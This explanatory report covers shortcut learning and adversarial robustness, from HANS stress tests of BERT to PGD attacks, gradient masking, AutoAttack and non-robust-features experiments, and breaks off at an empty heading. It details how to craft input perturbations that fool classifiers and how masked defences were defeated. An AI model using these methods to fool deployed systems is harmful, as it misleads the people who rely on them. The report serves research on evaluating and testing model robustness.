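# Searching for input changes that reveal unanticipated cues in machine-learning models

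## Why hand-picked tests miss cues nobody suspected

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, into an output, such as a label. Nobody writes down the rule it learns, and many rules can fit the same examples. One way to find out which rule a model has learned is to change an input and see whether the output changes. Such a change is a perturbation, and a cue is any property of the input that affects the model's output. Many cues are legitimate, such as an animal's shape when a model labels a photograph "cow". A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the grass in most photographs of cows.

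Researchers who worry about shortcuts often write a hand-picked test, which is a robustness test that changes one property they already suspect. An automated search instead tries many perturbations and keeps the ones that change the output. The case for the extra effort depends on what hand-picked tests miss, and the fairest way to judge that is by looking at what a very good one misses.

### A test built on a good guess

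In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It should answer *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. The standard training set in 2019 was MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 pairs. BERT, a language model from Google, got 84% of MNLI's test pairs right.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models reached such scores without working out what the sentences meant, and guessed at three heuristics they might be using instead. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The subsequence heuristic covers only hypotheses that appear in the premise as an unbroken run of words. The constituent heuristic also requires that run to be a complete grammatical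 unit.

MNLI's training data supported the guess, since 2,158 pairs fit the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. Even those 261 are weak counter-evidence, because 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about the word "not". Some models of the time also ignored word order, which made overlap an obvious cue for them to use.

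To check, McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from every template, 30,000 in all. In one pair where the heuristic fails, *The doctors visited the lawyer* does not entail *The lawyer visited the doctors*, though both sentences contain the same words. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not succeed by judging which sentence was more likely. When an example depended on a verb appearing in particular constructions, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each of those constructions.

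All four models were trained on MNLI. Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%. Each HANS cell gives three figures, for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs.

| Model | MNLI test accuracy | HANS, where the heuristic is right | HANS, where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
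| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

On pairs like the doctors and the lawyer, BERT scored zero.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the models' errors. Three linguists who had not heard of HANS averaged 97%. Crowd workers scored only 76%, so the material is not easy, but their errors fell about equally on both kinds of pair, while the models' errors fell almost entirely on one. BERT was also able to learn the task, since it scored 100% on every part of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data. But when they left some templates out of the added data, BERT scored zero on a type of passive sentence that does entail its hypothesis. They suspect it had learned a new shortcut from the remaining examples, namely that passive premises never entail anything.

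The overlap cue also affected models after BERT. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports HANS scores for a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. GPT-4 scored 94–100% on entailment pairs, but only 35–49% in four of the six conditions where the right answer was non-entailment.

### The heuristic that HANS could not reveal

HANS worked because its designers had correctly guessed, before writing any examples, that models used word overlap as a cue. Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise, which makes it a sharp test of that cue. For the same reason, HANS cannot measure how a model treats pairs that share few words.

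Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined those pairs. They sorted the pairs in SNLI, an older inference dataset, by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. At full overlap, BERT showed the bias that HANS tests for, scoring 99.7% on entailment pairs and 13.3% on the rest. When the share was above zero but below a fifth, the bias reversed, and BERT scored 55.5% on entailment pairs and 96.7% on the rest. The model treated a lack of shared words as a sign of non-entailment. This reverse bias covered a wider range of overlap than the bias HANS tests for, which had largely disappeared once overlap was below 100% but still at least 80%.

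Anyone using HANS to judge a repair would have missed the reverse bias. One of the remedies that Rajaee and colleagues tried trains a model alongside a deliberately weak one, so that the main model gains little from patterns the weak one can already pick up. This raised BERT's score from 29.3% to 62.2% on HANS pairs where the overlap heuristic fails, but on low-overlap pairs the repaired model did about as badly as the original. Rajaee and colleagues found the reverse bias by testing more of the range of word overlap, the same property HANS had tested, so both papers would have missed a cue unrelated to it.

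### Why a good test score does not help

Ordinary test accuracy usually doesn't reveal the cues that hand-picked tests miss, because the test data normally come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: judge by shape, judge by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. New pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned, because all three give the right answers. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, so it had learned position.

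A line of arithmetic makes the point general. Let *g* be the intended rule and *s* the shortcut rule. On any test set, the difference between their accuracies is at most the share of inputs on which they disagree:

|accuracy(*g*) − accuracy(*s*)| ≤ share of inputs where *g*(*x*) ≠ *s*(*x*)

If the two rules never disagree on the test data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. In MNLI, they rarely disagree. A model that answered "entailment" to every full-overlap pair in the training set would get 261 of the 392,702 pairs wrong, or less than 0.07%. On test data gathered the same way, these errors would lower the score by a similar amount, far too little to notice in a score of 84%.

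McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of its final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI data, but on sentences with subject and object swapped, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Somebody choosing among the copies by MNLI score could not have told which ones handled the swapped sentences well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out a similar problem in model development. The validation data that developers use to pick a model often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that depends on it appears to work well until it is deployed.

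A cruder check, which needs less guesswork, is to remove the information that a proper solution requires and measure how much accuracy remains. *MIRAGE* (2026) did this with four frontier models and six benchmarks of visual understanding. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, though some of that must be lucky guessing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) allowed for chance when it deleted words from MNLI. Without nouns, GPT-4o kept 49% of its above-chance performance, after a correction for its drift towards one answer. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it replies, kept 43% without nouns and 60% without verbs.

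Results like these are good evidence that something other than the intended solution is raising the score, but they don't identify what it is. The leftover accuracy could come from a shortcut, from test items the model has memorised, or from real meaning in the words that remain. To narrow this down, researchers generally check a list of suspected cues. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of six medical image-question datasets, looks for unusually specific answer options, text visible in the image, and annotations that point at the target. These checks are sensible, but they cover only cues that someone already suspected.

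### Whether being right is enough

How much these missed cues matter depends on what justifies a person in believing a model's output. A reliabilist accepts a result because the process that produced it is usually right. In *Why reliabilism is not enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that most people already take this attitude to machine learning without naming it, which would explain why they adopt systems they cannot inspect. People who hold the opposing view, here called explanationists, also ask why the result is right. Vandenburgh (2023) defends a version of this view, on which users can know that an output is correct only if the model bases its decision on the right features and would also work well in circumstances other than the actual ones.

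Reliabilism requires more than a high test score. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025), who defends the view, discusses a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. When its makers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original network had picked up some real regularity in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing its verdicts, because criminality is a legal and social category and nothing known about it supports inferring it from a face. For him, whether a process counts as reliable depends partly on its technical performance and partly on its fit with established knowledge and its survival of expert criticism. He also objects to looking for justification in a model's inner workings, because it is circular to support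 an output by citing the functions that produced it.

If every future sentence pair resembled those in MNLI, a reliabilist could accept BERT's answers but an explanationist could not. Once the inputs vary, both have reason to object. Durán understands reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, and HANS shows that BERT fails on cases any competent reader would include in that range. The remaining disagreement is over who sets the range, and whether passing the tests somebody thought of is evidence about how a model would do on tests nobody thought of. A reliabilist therefore also needs to know about unsuspected shortcuts, if only to learn where the model stops being reliable.

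Finding a model's cues would not be enough to explain the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful account of what a model relies on is still an account of the model. Establishing whether those features also cause the phenomenon takes theory or experiment from outside the model.

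### What a search has to decide

An automated search tries to find cues without being told what they are. In outline, it takes an input *x* and a model *f* and looks for

the change *t* in *T* that maximises *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*t*(*x*))), provided that *O*(*t*(*x*)) = *O*(*x*)

Here *T* is the search space, the set of perturbations the search may try. *D* is the quantity to be maximised, often the size of the shift in the model's output. *O* is the oracle, whoever or whatever decides the right answer for an altered input. Without it, a search could get a high *D* simply by turning a picture of a cow into a picture of a horse. The formula does not cover how to turn the winning perturbation into a named cue that a person can understand and test again. The best-known products of such searches are adversarial examples, inputs altered so that the model errs although the right answer has not changed.

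HANS fits the same outline, with a very small *T*. Its space contains thirty sentence templates, the quantity is the model's error, grammar determines the right answers, and the cues were named from the start.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) made the four decisions differently for the same dataset and the same kind of model. They showed a language model unlabelled MNLI examples and asked it to propose surface patterns, each with a description and a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. The patterns define the search space, and their descriptions supply the names. A statistical filter kept ten patterns that predict a label. A second language model then rewrote sentence pairs to remove each pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava measured how far BERT's probability for the associated label fell. A third model acted as the oracle and rejected rewrites that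 changed the relation between the sentences. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the right answer.

Nine of the ten patterns were cues for BERT, and six were cues for its successor, RoBERTa. The ten include three variants of word overlap, but also patterns that HANS was not designed to test: negation in the hypothesis, clashes between absolute words, and the hypothesis's length. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, was strongly tied to contradiction in the data, yet neither model used it. A pattern in the data makes a shortcut possible, but showing that a model uses it requires perturbing the input.

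This improves on a list of three, but it is limited evidence that the search can discover unsuspected cues. Ravuru and Srivastava picked BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had already established which shortcuts they use, and the model that proposed the patterns was very likely trained on papers about HANS. Their search space also excludes any cue that a true-or-false expression cannot capture, and they mention topic and style as examples. If the search had found nothing, that would have been evidence only against the cues it could express.

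So any of the four decisions can reintroduce the designer's assumptions. The search space may omit the cue, the measured quantity may fail to capture its effect, the oracle may misjudge the altered input, or the name may fit the perturbation badly. The following sections examine how much each decision reintroduces those assumptions, starting with the search space that researchers have studied most, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original.

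## Running a gradient search within a fixed distance of an input

Researchers call the space within a fixed distance of an input a norm ball. Interest in searching norm balls began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network give it a different label of their choosing. They found one for every picture and network they tried, usually too slight to notice. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". Random changes did far less damage, even when they were much stronger. Noise that made handwritten digits barely readable left about half of the answers correct, while the changes found by the search, about a sixteenth as strong, left none correct. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing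 Adversarial Examples*, then argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and used this idea to replace the slow search with a single calculation.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

An input *x* is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and a perturbation δ is a list of changes to add to them. Three measures of its size are common:

- The sum norm adds up the sizes of the changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
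- The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- The maximum norm is the size of the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A ball of radius ε around an input *x* contains every *x* + δ for which the chosen norm of δ is at most ε. Under the sum norm, the absolute changes to all the numbers in the input can total at most ε, so a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. Under the maximum norm, each number can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so a search can change every pixel by ε at once. For small colour photographs, a common choice is the maximum norm with a radius of about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

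Researchers usually keep the distance small enough to assume that every input within it has the same right answer, so they don't need an oracle to label each changed input. The report later discusses whether inputs this close together always have the same meaning.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search a norm ball is projected gradient descent (PGD). It became the usual test of image classifiers after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied it closely in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

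1. Choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The usual one is cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This is the quantity *D* from the previous section's formula.
2. Start from a random point in the ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose.
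4. Move each number a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If the new point lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. Under the maximum norm, this projection cuts each change back to between −ε and ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times. Then restart from another random point, and keep the worst result from all the runs.

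For the maximum norm, steps 3 to 5 fit on one line:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here *L* is the loss, *y* is the correct answer, ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, "sign" keeps only the sign of each component, and Π is the projection. The method increases the loss, but it is called descent because this is the same as descending the negative of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is a single such step of size ε from the original input. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used a typical recent set-up of 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius, with three restarts.

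For some models, theory gives the best perturbation exactly, and PGD comes close to it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction of PGD's perturbations with the optimum in small linear networks of this kind. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, PGD's perturbations scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while random perturbations scored about 0.

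Larger networks have no known optimum to compare against, so the evidence comes from restarts. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. But the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball. A search for cues may therefore return only one of many perturbations that raise the loss by about the same amount.

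### A worked example

Suppose a model multiplies the five numbers in an input by the weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), sums the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. If an input scores 5, how far can a perturbation within a radius of 1 lower the score?

Under the sum norm, the best plan is to make the whole change to the first input, where one unit lowers the score by 3, compared with 1 for each of the other inputs. The score falls to 2, and the answer stays "yes". Under the Euclidean norm, the best plan spreads the change in proportion to the weights, about 0.83 on the first input and 0.28 on each of the others. This lowers the score by √(3² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √13, or about 3.61, which is still not enough to change the answer. Under the maximum norm, all five inputs can move by a full unit. The score drops by 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, to −2, and the answer flips.

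PGD finds that last perturbation in four steps. Starting from the original input with a step size of 0.25, it lowers the score by 1.75 each time, from 5 to 3.25, 1.5, −0.25 and −2. The answer flips on the third step. The fourth step brings the perturbation to the corner of the ball, and the projection cancels any further movement.

All three figures follow from the dual-norm rule. For a linear score with weights *w*, the largest change within radius ε is

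max |*w* · δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε = ε‖*w*‖_q, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1

The sum norm has *p* = 1, so *q* is infinite and the rule gives the size of the largest weight. The maximum norm has infinite *p*, so *q* = 1 and the rule adds up the sizes of all the weights. The Euclidean norm has *p* = 2 and is its own dual. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof of the rule in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Hölder's inequality bounds *w* · δ by ‖*w*‖_q times ‖δ‖ₚ, and for each norm some perturbation reaches that bound. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves a version that also covers models that pass the linear score through a non-decreasing function, as logistic regression does.

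By the same rule, the answer flips at a radius equal to the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) derives this radius for all three norms. In the example, it is 5/3 ≈ 1.67 for the sum norm, 1.39 for the Euclidean norm and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 for the maximum norm, which is the only one below 1.

The rule also explains why tiny changes to a picture can change a model's score so much. Under the maximum norm, the change in score is the radius ε times the average absolute weight times the number of inputs, so it can grow with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s with 1.6% error. Changes of up to 0.25 per pixel raised its error to 99%.

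For nonlinear models, the gradient of the loss replaces the weights, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that the rule then holds approximately when the radius is small. Farther from the input, the gradient may point in a different direction, so PGD takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

Now suppose the first input is a length, and it is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. The number is ten times larger, so its weight has to be 0.3 for the model to give the same scores as before. The radius is still 1.

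| Norm | Largest change | Score left | Largest change, finer units | Score left, finer units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Euclidean | 3.61 | 1.39 | 2.02 | 2.98 |
| Maximum | 7 | −2 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

No perturbation in any of the three balls now flips the answer, although the model's output for every object is the same as before. A radius of 1 used to let the length vary by a centimetre and now lets it vary by only a millimetre. Under the sum norm, the search would now change one of the other four inputs instead, and a reader would conclude that the length hardly matters. People who work with images rarely run into this problem because pixels all share one unit, but a table of ages, incomes and temperatures has no common unit, so the scaling of its columns partly determines what the search will find.

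### When the gradient gives no useful direction

If PGD finds nothing, either the ball contains no perturbation that changes the model's answer or the search missed one. The best-known cause of a miss is gradient masking, where the gradient does not lead to the perturbations that change the answer.

This can happen in the linear model. Multiplying all its original weights by 100 leaves every answer the same but raises the score from 5 to 500, making the model almost perfectly confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong answer, which is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. PGD started from the original input therefore never moves. Yet under the maximum norm, exactly 1 in 360 points in the ball flips the answer, so a few thousand random guesses would reveal the failure.

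Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same fault in a published image classifier. The classifier's gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD had little effect. When they divided the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, PGD began to work.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe other causes of masking. A model may round its input, so that its output stays the same as the input changes slightly and then suddenly jumps. It may add randomness, which makes each gradient partly noise. Or it may feed its output back through itself so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The researchers examined nine defences against adversarial examples from one leading conference and found that seven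 relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They handled rounding by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

One way to look for masking is to restart the search more times. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on a digit classifier, one run of 100 steps left the model 91.8% accurate, and 20 restarts brought that down to 89.3%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect for a classifier of small photographs. Going up to 100 steps without restarts lowered its accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside check with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. Because the outside check used only 1,000 images, its figure could be off by a point or two, but probably not by more than four. Someone who had only added steps would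 have concluded that the search had finished. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, recommends using at least ten random starts and doubling the number of steps to confirm that the result doesn't change.

Another check is to run a search that uses only the model's outputs, for instance by trying small random changes and moving towards the ones that help. Such a search has less information than PGD, so it should almost never succeed on an input where PGD fails. If it does, the gradient is probably masked. If it also fails, that is weaker evidence that the gradient is not masked, because randomness in a model can defeat gradient-free searches too.

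The simplest way to check that the search works is to raise the radius. A larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does, so a working search should lower accuracy at least as much, and at some radius it must succeed every time. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no model can do better than guess on that. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, so its search, a single gradient step, must have failed.

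Plotting the loss around an input can also expose masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a loss surface full of spikes, on which a gradient search has little chance of succeeding. Turning off the model's randomness removed most of the spikes. But a smooth plot is poor evidence that a model is robust. Durgule trained models on small pictures of clothing and found similar loss curves and gradient patterns in models that differed substantially in how well they withstood PGD.

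Passing all these checks does not rule out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, constructed a case in which the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues were absent, but masking was still the main source of the apparent robustness. A check can also be too easy to pass. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of quantum machine-learning models, applied four checks, and all 50 of its comparisons passed. One check required the loss to rise with the radius, but it used a curve that carries over the best perturbation from every smaller radius, so it could hardly have failed. The audit also reports the separate runs, in which the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40.

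A sensible minimum is to run several different kinds of search and count an input as safe only if all of them fail on it. Croce and Hein combined four searches in a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the nearest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found all but two less robust than reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Even developers with good reason to test carefully had overestimated robustness, so one run of plain PGD that finds nothing is weak evidence that an unfamiliar model is robust.

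### The cheapest change hides other cues

A search can also work perfectly and still miss cues, because it looks only for the change that does the most damage within the radius. In the linear model under the sum norm, it changes only the first input, so a reader learns nothing about the other four, which together affect the score more than the first does. When this happens, repeated runs typically return the same change. Under the maximum norm, the search moves all five inputs by the same amount, so the perturbation doesn't show that one of them matters three times as much as any other.

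Restarting the search from different points does not solve this problem. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) notes that for a linear classifier, the usual search for a smallest change has only one minimum, so every start leads to the same result. For tabular data such as credit applications, the paper proposes forbidding each change the search has already used and searching again until nothing new is found. In the worked example, once the first input is forbidden, the largest remaining effect is 1, from changing any one of the other four. Forbidding those one at a time reveals the rest, and the list of effects, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, recovers the model's weights.

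*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) applies the same idea to counterfactual images, which are realistic generated variants of a picture that change the model's answer. It adds up the differences between the original and each earlier variant at every pixel, then bars the next search from regions that have already changed. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) instead restricts each new search to directions that differ from those already found. This method generally searches for only one or two variants per picture, because few distinct ones exist, and then groups the directions found across the dataset, so searching many inputs may reveal more cues than searching one input many times.

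Blocking also has a weakness, because its designer has to decide what counts as a different cue. If the block covers a region, a search that has changed the grass to the left of a cow can then change the grass on the right and return the same cue twice. If an animal's outline and coat texture are both cues, blocking the region where one was found may also block the other.

Cues that can substitute for each other are even harder to find. Suppose a model answers "cow" whenever it detects either grass or a cow's outline. A search has to remove both to change the answer. If the searcher then prevents changes to the grass and searches again, the grass will keep the answer at "cow" however the outline changes, so the second search will find nothing even though the model uses the outline.

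## Are the perturbations found real cues? The non-robust-features experiments

When PGD changes a model's answer, the perturbation usually looks like faint noise. That noise may have reversed a pattern that occurs in ordinary photographs and helps the model classify them, in which case a tester learns something about where the model's accuracy comes from. Or it may have triggered an odd response to inputs unlike anything the model normally receives, which may be a fault in one trained copy that is absent from the next.

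Early researchers mostly gave blind-spot explanations, attributing the perturbations' effect to either the high dimensionality of images or accidents of the training sample. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many perturbations reverse patterns that really predict the label, which they called non-robust features. To test this, they built altered training sets and measured what a new model learned from them.

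### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature *f* is any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over the data, they define three kinds:

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
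- It is γ-robustly useful if E[min over δ in Δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation in Δ.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and the worst perturbations in Δ make its average correlation negative.

People choose the search space Δ, so the same feature can be robust under one choice and non-robust under another. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1 in those classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

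| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Worst-case usefulness, radius 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Worst-case usefulness, radius 0.3 | 0.49 | −1.79 |

The second number is the better predictor. It is a robust feature if perturbations can be up to 0.05 long, but a non-robust one if they can be up to 0.3 long.

Ordinary training uses whatever lowers the loss, so it doesn't distinguish between the two numbers. Adversarial training trains the model on the worst perturbations found inside Δ, which removes the benefit of any feature that those perturbations can reverse. In the rest of this section, "robust model" means an adversarially trained model.

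### Filtering a dataset through a robust model

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should produce a robust model without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained a robust model against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5.
2. For each training photograph *x*, they recorded *g*(*x*), the values in the model's last layer before its output. The model's answer depends only on these values, so they represent the features it uses.
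3. They picked another training photograph at random and altered it by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its values as close as possible to *g*(*x*).
4. They gave the altered photograph the label of *x*.
5. They trained a new model on the altered photographs in the ordinary way.

Since step 3 starts from a random photograph, any features the robust model doesn't use should be unrelated to the new label. This assumes that gradient descent doesn't change those features. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model as the filter.

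| Training | Accuracy | Under attack, radius 0.25 | Under attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through the robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through the ordinary model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller radius. Weak attacks don't seem to explain the gain, since accuracy levelled off at about 48% under both PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a second kind of attack. The control also rules out the filtering itself as the cause.

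Still, the new model is much less robust than the one that supplied its features, and the gap widens under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with the maximum norm. At a radius of 8/255, about 0.03, their robust model was 61.6% accurate and the model trained on filtered photographs only 2.0%. They found that most successful attacks on the second model still exploited non-robust features, so the filter does not remove these features completely. The experiment does show that the data affect how vulnerable a model becomes.

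### Training on photographs that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests the opposite claim, that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs.

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the original photographs.
2. For each photograph, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they always took the next class in the list, so that every cat had the target "deer" and every dog had the target "frog".
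3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the model answer with the target class, keeping the perturbation within a Euclidean length of 0.5.
4. They relabelled the perturbed photograph with its target.
5. They trained a new model on these photographs and labels, and tested it on normal photographs with the right labels.

In the fixed-target training set, a person sees ordinary cats labelled "deer" and ordinary dogs labelled "frog". Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment with a perturbation radius of 3 on restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal groups.

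| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Someone who learned from the visible content of the fixed-target photographs would score lower, because they would, for example, label every cat a deer.

The new model must have learned to recognise deer from something that the photographs labelled "deer" have in common. They all show cats, so the signal that points to real deer must be in the perturbations. If the perturbations only exploited blind spots in the first model, their patterns would not appear in normal photographs of deer, and learning them would not help on the test. But the new model recognises many deer in normal photographs, so those photographs must contain something like the pattern that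 PGD added to the cats.

Two more checks support this reading. Ilyas and colleagues first scored the fixed-target model against the shifted labels, under which a cat counts as a "deer". It scored 16.2%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible animals. They then rebuilt the training set with perturbations made against a robust model, whose features small perturbations can't reverse. A model trained on that set scored 5.8% on the right labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected if it learned from the visible animals.

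The result surprised other researchers, and the online journal *Distill* invited several of them to examine it. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Both wrote their own code for the second experiment and found the same effect.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) nevertheless identifies a flaw in the random-target version. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by at most 0.1. This is too little to reverse its sign, so the feature is robust. Choosing targets at random makes the feature's original value unrelated to the new labels, but PGD then raises the feature slightly when the target is "cat" and lowers it slightly when the target is "dog". This creates a weak correlation between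 a robust feature and the new label, which a model could learn from.

To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear model on only ten provably robust linear features. With random targets it scored 23.5% on normal photographs, so leakage accounts for a real part of the 63.3%. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak more. With fixed targets his model scored 6.81%, below chance. In that case, a cat's feature value falls only from 1 to 0.9 before the photograph is labelled "deer", so a model trained on robust features learns to label cats as deer.

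In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their replies to comments on the original paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that leakage occurs and explain that they designed the fixed-target version partly to exclude it. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) later ran the experiment on five medical-image datasets and got above-chance accuracy on all of them. Accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. But they used only random targets, so the same caution applies, and some of that accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

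### Perturbations that are only bugs

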